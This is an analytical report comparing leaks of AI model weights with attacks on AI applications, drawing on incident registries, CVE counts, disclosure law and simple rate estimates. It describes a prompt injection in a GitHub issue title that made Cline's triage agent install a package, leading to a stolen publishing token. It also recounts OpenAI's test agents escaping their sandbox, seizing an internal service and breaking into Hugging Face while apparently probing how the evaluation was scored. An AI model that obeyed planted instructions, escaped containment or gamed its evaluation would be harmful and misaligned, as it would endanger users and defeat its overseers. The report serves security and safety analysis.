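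The same paragraph of Kodathala's paper shows how lists of AI incidents become inflated. Two of its "publicly reported incidents" are vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, and Kodathala cites no attack that used either. Another is an espionage campaign in which coding agents reportedly did 80 to 90% of the work against roughly 30 targets. Kodathala calls these agents "hijacked", but the attackers used them as tools, and Kodathala does not suggest that the targets were vulnerable because they used AI.

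### Cline and prompt injection in the wild

Cline is an open-source coding assistant, and anyone with a GitHub account can file a bug report or request about it. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent, running Anthropic's model Claude, to read and sort these reports as they arrived, and gave it permission to run commands. An instruction in the title of a report could therefore make the agent run a stranger's code on the systems the maintainers used to build and publish Cline.

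Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the problem. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that an attacker could use the sorting agent to get the credentials for Cline's nightly test releases. These had the same powers as those for its normal releases, so the attacker could have sent malware to millions of developers. The weakness existed from 21 December 2025 until 9 February 2026.

Khan reported the vulnerability privately on 1 January. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) lists three further attempts to reach the maintainers, all unanswered. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and the maintainers removed the vulnerable workflow about half an hour later.

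Somebody else had already used it on 28 January, when an account called "glthub-actions", with a lower-case L in place of the first "i", filed a report on Cline's real project. Its title contained an instruction for the agent to install a package before continuing its work. Khan had tested almost the same wording on a public copy of the project, and Bargury thinks the attacker found it there. The report has since been deleted, but Bargury recovered it from an archive of public GitHub activity.

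On 17 February an intruder used a stolen publishing token to release a new version of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that the only change made the installer also install OpenClaw, a legitimate and popular AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, during which the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations on the same day.

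Cline's maintainers have confirmed that the token was compromised and the release was unauthorised. The evidence that the planted instruction led to the token's theft is strong but partly circumstantial. The instruction was certainly there, the weakness exposed this kind of credential, and The Hacker News treats the connection as established. Cline's advisory also credits Khan, which suggests that the maintainers saw a connection too. But the attacker's scripts have disappeared from GitHub, and Bargury did much of his investigation with an AI tool. He published the tool's working sessions, so others can check how he reached his conclusions.

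The route that Bargury describes required the injection, because a conventional program that sorted reports by keyword would not have treated a title as an instruction. But the model's susceptibility was only part of the problem. The agent had more permissions than sorting required, and the credentials for test releases could also publish real ones. The token used on 17 February still worked eight days after the maintainers had removed the workflow, so removing it did not end the attacker's access.

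A different model might have refused the instruction. Kodathala tested 15 recent models on eight attacks based on published failures of agents. Among the models that completed the whole test, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. Eight scenarios are too few to rank the models reliably, and Kodathala ran the test to promote a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. But the spread suggests that an attacker's success can depend on which model the victim uses.

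Bargury found that the same account had attacked a test repository belonging to New Relic, a software-monitoring company, just before it attacked Cline. That attack did not need prompt injection. The attacker hid a command in the name of a branch (a separate line of work within a project), and an ordinary script would have run it. New Relic had invited researchers to look for weaknesses in that repository. This invitation and the harmless choice of OpenClaw led Bargury to believe that the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration.

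Even if he is right, Cline's users had not agreed to take part. Khan's discovery alone would have earned the grade *demonstrated*. The later attack raises it to *loss confirmed* because the maintainers acknowledge that the publishing token got out. The grade does not mean that users suffered much harm. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs judged the overall impact of what the intruder did to be low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the installer did not start its background service. Bargury, who was more concerned with what the intruder could have done with the same access, objected to Cline's low severity rating.

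The attacker's goal at Cline also differed from that of the Slack and Copilot demonstrations, which made an assistant search for private text and send it out. At Cline, the planted instruction gave the attacker initial access to the system that published the product, and the attack affected people who had never used the agent that read the instruction.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold solutions to the test.

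Hugging Face detected the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day, saying that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally (OpenAI, 2026). However, according to OpenAI's later technical report, the alert that led it to the connection came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public.

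Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The records include the agents' route through other parties' systems, so the timeline starts two days before the date OpenAI gives for the compromise of Hugging Face's own servers.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of those servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered four accounts on other services using login details that people had accidentally exposed online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

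Neither company lists model weights among what the agents took from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's first statement said only that it had found no tampering with public models, which does not rule out the copying of private ones. According to Elastic, which sells security software, Hugging Face later reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to security challenges in five datasets. If that report is complete, the agents took no customer's private model. The finding depends on Hugging Face's own investigation, but the company had a strong record to work from and good reason to warn any customer whose model had been taken.

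After the research model had carried out most of the attack, OpenAI moved the model's weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It did this to stop the model from running again, and did not report that anyone had copied the model.

Accounts differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI wrote that they went to extreme lengths to find solutions to ExploitGym. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, concluded in their August 2026 report that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their analysis covers the attack itself but not the weeks of earlier trouble. Hugging Face lost private files either way, so the agents' motive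 made little practical difference to it.

The earlier incidents are the strongest evidence that the main failure was in containment. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software service to pass messages. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and restarted its security evaluations on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again, and they later used another previously unknown flaw in the same service to get around OpenAI's controls.

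Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, which it ran on its own computers. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack commands. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

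### Other developers' agents, and where these cases belong

Besides OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also had models that hacked real systems. Axios reports that these hacks happened during tests before release and that both companies disclosed them in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. Axios does not mention stolen weights in its account of these break-ins.

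The Hugging Face intrusion does not qualify as a weight leak, because the agents took code, credentials and test material.

The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't qualify as an application case either. The agents got in through ordinary flaws in the software that processes datasets, together with credentials that people had left exposed. They did not need to manipulate a model at Hugging Face. A human intruder could have used the same flaws, and the result would then have been an ordinary data breach at a company that works with AI.

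The episode is unusual because OpenAI lost control of its own agents. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, sensibly separates what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed them to do. A model that looks for shortcuts can do little harm if its test environment contains it, but this environment had weaknesses the agents could exploit, and staff let the testing continue after the first warnings.

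The intrusion still has some bearing on weight security, since Hugging Face stores models as well as datasets. It is unclear whether the agents could have reached private models, and they had no apparent interest in them. The intrusion is a poor test of how well Hugging Face protects weights because nobody is known to have tried to copy them.

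## Counting the cases and correcting for what stays hidden

The public record so far contains nine cases of exploited applications and five weight leaks, but the weight leaks account for three of the four confirmed losses.

| Evidence grade | Weight leaks | Application cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 2 (Stable Diffusion XL 0.9, Llama 3.1 405B) | 0 |
| Demonstrated | 0 | 7 (Slack AI, EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch, GitHub's connector, Antigravity) |
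| Exploited | 0 | 1 (MathGPT) |
| Loss confirmed | 3 (NovelAI, LLaMA, Miqu) | 1 (Cline) |
| Total | 5 | 9 |

Both claimed leaks came just before a planned release, and leaving them out reduces the total for leaked weights to three. MathGPT's grade assumes its owner had not agreed to the attack. The table omits the Drift token theft, the tampered Amazon Q release and the counterfeit Postmark tool because the attackers in those cases did not need to manipulate a model.

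The grades differ mainly because a posted file proves that the weights leaked, whereas seven of the application cases were only demonstrations by researchers.

The application total also depends on how long the search lasts. Adding Willison's list of 14 earlier flaws alone would raise the number of demonstrated cases to about 20. The ratio of nine to five therefore means little without a check against larger collections with stated rules.

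### What the larger collections count

Three collections are large enough for such a check: the registry of agent failures by Kumar and colleagues; the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI; and a tally of AI-related CVEs by the security company Trend Micro. None of them covers weight leaks well.

| Collection | What qualifies | Size | Researchers' demonstrations | Weight leaks |
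|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event with a mechanism specific to agents | 487 records, up to September 2026 | Included | Mostly outside its scope |
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | Incident numbers up to 1,828 by mid-November 2026 | Normally excluded | Probably outside its scope, unless the model then causes harm |
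| Trend Micro's tally | A software flaw with a CVE number that affects AI systems | 6,086 CVEs, 2018–2025 | Included if the flaw has a CVE | Only flaws that might lead to one |

For the registry, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, from vendors' advisories to court records. They included a case only if they could retrieve a source and quote the passage that established it. The case also had to involve something specific to agents, such as tool use, retrieval or delegated authority. This last requirement excludes deepfakes and jailbreaks that produce only text. It would also exclude most weight leaks, because copying a file doesn't require an agent.

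| How the case became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody observed an attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A finder reported a flaw to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated an attack | 86 | 3 |

The application cases in this comparison involve an attacker and a generative AI system that acted. Their closest match in the registry is a group of 298 records, of which 47 (16%) involved realised harm. Of those 47, 44 were attacks in the wild. The registry also covers misuse, so some of those attackers may have used an agent as their own tool instead of turning a victim's agent against its owner.

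EchoLeak belongs to the registry's least autonomous group, the assistants. That group has 83 records in which a generative system acted. Of these, 76 are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, one of which involved realised harm, and only three are attacks or attempts in the wild. This much larger collection therefore shows the same pattern as the Slack and Copilot cases, with many proven flaws and hardly any known victims.

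The registry also depends heavily on a few publishers. One independent research site, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that site raises the harmful share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. One prolific research site can thus make agents look less harmful by publishing more demonstrations. When Kumar and colleagues resampled whole sources instead of single records, the 95% interval for the harmful share widened from 20–29% to 15–38%.

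### How inclusion rules decide what becomes an incident

The AI Incident Database defines incidents by harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. They classify a hazard that has not yet led to a harmful event as an "issue", and they presume that a security demonstration that causes no harm is not an incident.

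Slack AI and EchoLeak would normally count as issues, not incidents, under these rules. The database includes a press report on EchoLeak, Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), but this does not show that EchoLeak was classed as an incident, because the database accepts reports on both.

A weight leak would probably fail the test for a different reason. Somebody took the model, and nothing it did caused the loss. Atherton and McGregor give a similar example, an AI programme that exposes employees' data through ordinary access controls, and place it outside the database's scope. Harm from later use of a model can qualify. The AI Incident Database's *LLaMA* page lists a Chinese surveillance campaign that reportedly used a Llama model. By February 2025, when the campaign was reported, Meta was publishing Llama models openly, so the campaign may have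 had nothing to do with the 2023 leak.

Most of the database's entries concern other kinds of harm. Those from November 2026 include an autonomous bus that hit a stone wall and a romance scam that used voice-changing software. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a research project, sorts these incidents by type of risk. Its largest category is malicious actors, followed by failures and limitations of AI systems. An earlier version of its *AI Incident Tracker* classified most of the recent cases involving malicious actors as fraud, scams or targeted attacks rather than cyberattacks.

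The project uses language models to sort incidents, and *How is AI harming us?* puts the number sorted at 1,600. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that the best models agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But the test used only ten incidents, so one changed label could move a score by ten percentage points. This is enough evidence for a broad ranking of risks, but not for fine comparisons.

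Growth in the database is also a poor measure of failure. Booth (2026) reported in *Time* that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but the editors' habits affect such figures. Atherton (2026) explains that some of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 came from working through older reporting, including a batch from Kosovo.

Similar cases can get different labels even within one collection. The OECD's automated monitor, which listed about 19,051 incidents and hazards in November 2026, has entries on two flaws from August 2024. *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024) classes the Slack flaw as plausible future harm, while *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024) calls an attack on Copilot "realized". That attack combined prompt injection with text hidden in invisible characters. Researchers found both flaws, and both vendors issued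 patches. An AI system generated the explanations in both entries. A count of realised attacks would include the Copilot case but not the Slack one, even though the evidence for each is much the same kind.

### Where the catalogued software flaws are

Counting CVE entries doesn't require judging harm, because a flaw can be listed even if it has harmed no one. In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues searched Trend Micro's database of 330,239 CVEs by keyword, then had a language model check which results concerned AI and sort those into eight categories.

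| Category | CVEs, 2018–2025 | Share of the 6,086 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU software and AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% |
| AI model security | 876 | 14.4% |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% |
| Agentic AI | 363 | 6.0% |
| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% |
| MCP servers | 102 | 1.7% |

The shares add up to about 135% because one flaw can belong to several categories. The category counts total 8,204, which is 2,118 more than the number of flaws.

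Three of the categories resemble AI applications: LLM tools, agents and MCP servers. Together they contain between 1,243 flaws (20.4% of the total), if every agent and MCP flaw also has the LLM label, and 1,708 (28.1%), if the categories don't overlap. The total therefore doesn't support the claim that known AI vulnerabilities cluster in applications.

The total does not show that applications are safer either. GPUs are the chips that run most large models, and the GPU category consists mainly of memory errors in drivers and similar software. People also use these drivers for games and graphics, so how many of the flaws count as AI flaws is partly a matter of choice. Excluding every flaw with the GPU label leaves 2,959, and the three application categories could make up to 58% of those.

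Few of the application flaws would meet the test used here, which is whether the attack needed a model. Girnus and colleagues had the weakness type for 664 of the CVEs. The most common was cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, followed by code injection and unsafe file loading. These weaknesses are much older than language models, and an attacker can usually exploit them without influencing one. Some of the command-injection flaws may be prompt injections, but prompt injection is not one of the ten most common types.

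The GPU flaws matter more for weight security than their label suggests. Many let an attacker gain higher privileges or escape from a container, which isolates one program from others on the same machine. The attacker might then reach a model that another program is running. The model-security category also covers flaws in the servers that run models, and Girnus and colleagues list model theft among the consequences. The tally therefore includes flaws that could allow weight theft, but it does not record whether any theft occurred.

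Application flaws are growing faster than GPU and hardware flaws. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of CVEs rose from 419 to 756 for LLM tools and from 74 to 263 for agents, while GPU and hardware flaws grew by 21.6%. Girnus and colleagues conclude that attackers are following AI into production. That goes beyond their evidence, since researchers may have found many of the flaws.

The data from Girnus and colleagues show how attention changes the count. AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mostly because Google audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning framework. The increase does not mean that the software became almost three times as dangerous. Trend Micro also runs a programme that rewards people who report flaws, and the hacking contest Pwn2Own added an AI category in 2025. Girnus and colleagues expect the contest to lead to more findings in 2026.

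### Why some failures become public more easily

Anyone with an account can attack their own copy of an assistant and publish the result. Outsiders can't test a developer's weight storage this way, and trying to break in without permission is likely a crime. Hacktron AI and Cathedral Systems got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither showed whether it could have taken the weights. This unequal access raises the number of known application flaws relative to known weaknesses in weight storage.

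The CVE system strengthens the same bias. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a weight file should not normally get a CVE number, because the faults lie in the software that loads it or controls access to it. Even when someone extracts weights through a model's answers, the paper places the fault in the application. NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for a model deliberately trained with a hidden backdoor.

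NVIDIA publishes models, so it has some interest in keeping CVEs off them. But its rule also leaves responsibility with the frameworks and drivers it sells, and the reasoning is sound for repairs, since a leaked file contains nothing to patch. A count of CVEs is still skewed toward applications, because a flaw in Copilot gets an entry and a stolen copy of a model does not.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have a less uniform effect. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel for reports, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Model extraction, one kind of attack on weights, was in scope 90% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection, the main attack on assistants.

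This helps less than it seems, because extraction works through the product's public interface and a researcher still can't test whether an employee could copy the stored file. The missing reporting channels also hide application flaws, since a finder with nobody to tell may give up. Piao and colleagues found that many makers of generative AI applications had a policy that did not mention AI. A finder might doubt that such a company would accept a prompt injection as a security flaw, and Slack's first reply to PromptArmor shows that this doubt can be justified.

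Publicity more clearly skews the public record, which contains too many demonstrations relative to real attacks. A security company that demonstrates an attack on a famous product gains attention and sometimes customers, while a criminal who uses the same attack benefits from keeping quiet. The resulting record makes applications look weak and their users look unharmed, and the second impression may be as misleading as the first.

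Theft of weights is harder to see. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice only if somebody examines a record of the transfer. A company that notices may say nothing, to protect its reputation or an investigation. The leaks that became public came from people who wanted others to have the files, which may be why none of them looks like espionage. Undetected and undisclosed thefts lower the count, and nobody outside the companies and intelligence services can tell by how much.

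Attacks on assistants can also go unnoticed. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires companies to keep logs of certain AI systems for at least six months. An attacker who plants instructions gradually could take longer than that, and the evidence might be gone before anyone suspects an attack.

Known victims may also be few because attackers seldom need to manipulate a model. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software because these methods are cheaper and more reliable. The Drift thefts fit this explanation well. But the studies predate most of today's agents, and an agent that can send mail or run code is a more attractive target than a chatbot that can only talk. There are probably few known victims because model manipulation is both rare and poorly detected, but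 the public record doesn't show how much each contributes.

According to a slide published by NIST, the US standards agency, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported. For a comparison of leaked weights and exploited applications, the overall rate of underreporting matters less than whether the rate differs between the two. The law is one reason to expect that it does.

### Which thefts a developer must report

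California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so that clause would not cover a spy service that copied a model and used it quietly. The state also keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries.

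The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further. It made the theft of weights reportable if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027, so it can't have influenced the record so far.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers weight theft most directly. It lists weight exfiltration as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach and calls for a first report within five days. Pustozerova and colleagues call its Commitment 9 the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. The commitment applies to providers of models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary, and the reports go to the EU's AI Office, which does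 not have to publish them.

Assistants come under different rules. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed its main requirements for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and a general workplace assistant would usually fall outside the high-risk class anyway. The GDPR, an older data-protection law, is more useful here because a company that loses personal data, through a chatbot or any other route, must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours. Model weights are not usually treated as personal data, so a developer that loses them may have no such duty.

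Real losses through applications are therefore somewhat more likely to come to light than real thefts of weights. But all these duties depend on the company first discovering the loss.

### What the absence of known thefts can rule out

A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much we can infer from the lack of public reports of weight theft. Suppose that frontier developers have kept closed weights for a total of *N* developer-years (five developers over four years would give *N* = 20), that each developer suffers thefts at an average rate of *r* per year, and that each theft has a chance *d* of becoming public.

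The expected number of publicly known thefts is then *N* × *d* × *r*. If thefts occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*N* × *d* × *r*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is

*r* ≈ 3 / (*N* × *d*).

| Chance that a theft becomes public (*d*) | Upper bound on thefts per developer per year | Thefts over 20 developer-years at that rate |
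|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 30 |

If every theft became public, 20 years without a reported theft would make it unlikely that developers lose their weights more than about once in seven years. If only one theft in ten became public, the same record would be compatible with three thefts every two years at each developer. These figures are upper limits rather than estimates, and the true rate could be zero in every row.

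The assumptions are generous. Thefts may not be independent, since one spy service might rob several developers in the same month, and clustering makes the absence of known thefts less informative. The rate of theft has probably changed as the models became more valuable. A theft from last year has had less time to come out than one from 2023, so *d* should be lower for recent years, when there was most to steal. Above all, nobody has a sound estimate of *d*. Counting more developers would raise *N* modestly, but *d* could plausibly be 0.5 or 0.01, a range that would change the bound fiftyfold.

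By the same formula, a lack of public cases limits the possible rate more tightly for assistants than for developers. If there were no publicly known thefts through a planted instruction in 3,000 assistant-years, the upper bound would be 0.1 per assistant per year even if only one such theft in 100 became public. That is lower than the bound for developers with perfect disclosure, because there are so many more assistants in which a theft could have happened.

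### Dividing by exposure

Accounting for exposure can also reverse a comparison of public cases. Suppose, again for illustration, that researchers have found 30 flaws among 3,000 AI applications, each in a different application, and that two of the 40 models their developers meant to restrict have leaked. Known flaws outnumber leaks 15 to one, but only 1% of the applications had a known flaw, while 5% of the restricted models leaked.

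The reversal is uncertain because it depends on only two leaks. A standard 95% interval for two leaks among 40 models runs from about 0.6% to 17%, while the interval for 30 flawed products among 3,000 runs from about 0.7% to 1.4%. The first interval contains the second, so we could not tell from these figures which rate is higher. One leak more or fewer would change the models' rate by 2.5 percentage points.

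The units are also open to dispute. Counting every version of a model separately would lower the leak rate. Copilot could count as one product or as many thousands of deployments, and several of the flaws described above affected the same Microsoft products. If the 30 flaws were in only ten products, the share of flawed products would be a third of 1%. There is also no agreed count of restricted models or deployed agents.

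The two percentages also compare vulnerabilities in applications with actual losses of model weights. A fairer comparison would be between leaked models and products through which an attacker had taken data. For most of the recorded flaws, no such theft is known. Comparing weaknesses instead would require knowing how many developers have a serious hole in their weight storage, which outsiders can't test.

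Hidden cases could change the result again. If researchers have found only one in five of the flawed products, the true number is 150 and their share is 5%, the same as for the models. If three more restricted models have leaked without anyone noticing, the models' share rises to 12.5%.

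## Comparing the harm done by each kind of failure

Leaked models and exploited applications differ in the kind of harm they do as well as the amount. A count of cases doesn't show this, because it gives a leaked frontier model the same weight as a leaked password. An exploited assistant mostly harms the customers who use it, and the vendor can fix the flaw for all of them at once. A leaked model can harm people who have never heard of it, and nobody can take it back, but it gives a thief less of an advantage as openly released models catch up.

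### Who suffers, and how many at once

When an attacker exploits an assistant, the victims are the vendor's customers and the people whose details those customers hold. An assistant can leak only what it can read, which limits the damage from any one attack. EchoLeak, for example, could take what Copilot had in its context for one conversation. The total damage could still be large because thousands of organisations use the same product. In the Drift thefts, one supplier's weakness exposed many organisations.

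A weight leak first harms the developer, which loses exclusive use of a model it paid to train. It harms other people only if somebody uses the copy against them, for instance to write fraudulent messages or find flaws in their software. Those victims may not be the developer's customers, so they can't protect themselves by choosing a safer product. Their number has no fixed limit, but it could be zero if the thief is a rival who wants the model for ordinary business.

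The developer of a leaked model also can't see how people use the stolen copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could not have done any of this if the same people had been running a stolen copy.

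### What can be undone, and how long the harm lasts

Confidential information that leaks through an AI assistant is as hard to recover as leaked model weights. A company can replace a stolen password as soon as it notices the theft, but it can't take back a stolen contract or medical file. The vendor can prevent further losses through the same flaw by patching the assistant centrally, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, whereas people can go on using and copying published weights indefinitely.

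A leaked model would be just as hard to withdraw as an openly released one. After the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 was openly released, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the model was eventually pulled, but copies still circulate widely.

Developers can't repair the copies either. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's openly released Kimi 2.6 to give instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. It told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and heard nothing back. Even if Moonshot had fixed the model promptly, the fix would have reached only the people who chose to download it. Some users remove a model's refusals by altering its weights, which is called abliteration, and Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

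A secret theft is as irreversible as a public leak, but it gives fewer people the model. A spy service has good reason to keep its copy to itself, so hobbyists and petty criminals would probably never get it. However, the thief might be a state with the chips and staff to make full use of the model.

Leaked weights can circulate forever, but the advantage they give fades as newer models come out and running costs fall. About four and a half months after LLaMA leaked, Meta published Llama 2, and people could then download a newer model with permission. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* cites a finding by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, that the cost of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens to about $0.40 in the three years to 2026. Anyone who had stolen GPT-4 in 2023 would now hold a model whose performance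 others can rent very cheaply.

Stolen customer data loses its value less predictably. A login code may be useless within minutes, while a health record can embarrass the patient for life.

### Whether the harm grows with the model's capability

The more capable a model is, the more harm a leak of its weights can do, because the thief gets everything the model can do. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind two encryption standards. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* reports that the company tested the method and found it posed no practical threat to widely used systems. Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government. A thief with the same model could use it on similar problems without telling anyone.

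In an application, the model's ability matters less than what the application allows it to do. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, advises treating the model inside an agent as "maximally malicious", so that the agent's tools and permissions limit the damage. By this reasoning, a mediocre model that can make payments is more dangerous than an excellent one that can only read public web pages. Capability still increases the risk indirectly, because companies give better models more work and more access. Better models may also refuse more planted instructions, though Kodathala's small test suggests that expensive models don't always do so.

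### What the LLaMA and Miqu leaks are known to have caused

In a June 2023 letter, US senators warned that people could misuse LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They found it "easy to imagine" spammers and cybercriminals adopting the model, as quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*, and said that such models "will always be available to bad actors". Fortune reported that advocates of open research, however, expected the leak to do some good by putting pressure on developers to establish safeguards.

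The senators' warnings were mostly predictions. HeySoCal's *Senators voice concerns over Meta's AI language model LLaMA* reports that they also cited cases of people using LLaMA to create profiles on the dating app Tinder. Such a profile could be the first step in a romance scam, but the article mentions no victim.

Evidence from other sources is also weak, and none of it connects a particular victim to either leaked file. Ortega's Discord chatbot and the Chinese surveillance campaign in the AI Incident Database could both have used lawful copies, so neither can be traced to the leak. The first reports on Miqu covered its origin and test scores, and appeared too early to record any later misuse.

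There may still have been victims. Even a thorough search would probably miss most misuse of a leaked model, because a fraudulent message does not show which model wrote it and a model on a private computer sends no logs to its developer.

Openly released models offer some indirect evidence about the harm from leaked weights. By December 2025, anyone could download much stronger models than LLaMA, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Transformer, a newsletter worried about such releases, acknowledged that there were still few concrete examples of people using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm, though it mentioned reports of some cyberattacks. LLaMA and Miqu were weaker, so they probably didn't cause much serious harm either.

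The same evidence is less reassuring about newer models. Rescorla argues that models are already useful to attackers, and cites research in which openly released ones could find and exploit software flaws.

### Do open models make a leak harmless?

A weight leak endangers the public only if it gives attackers abilities they did not already have. If they can download an equally capable model for free, the leak adds almost nothing to what they can do. On this view, the harm depends on how far the leaked model is ahead of the best open one and how long that lead lasts.

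Rescorla uses similar reasoning to argue against restricting open models. He says capable ones are already widely available, so restrictions would not stop determined criminals. He recommends reducing the damage that misuse can do, for example by controlling the materials needed for chemical weapons.

Several groups have estimated closed models' lead over open ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a general index. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared leading Chinese open models with earlier closed ones, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Barry's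 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the gap in hacking ability alone.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo) | 177 days |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
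| UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV, July 2026 | Performance of leading Chinese open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. But the report's estimate falls between Raschka's and Barry's, so the advocacy does not seem to have distorted it much.

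The lag also changes over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model. The UK institute's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, which suggests open models are catching up. Progress is less steady in Mozilla's benchmark comparison, where closed models led by about eight percentage points in January 2024, by almost nothing in February 2025, and later by 3.3 points.

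Based on these figures, someone who stole the best public model today would probably be about three to seven months ahead of people using open models. The lead would be much shorter for an older model such as Miqu, and only days for one about to be published.

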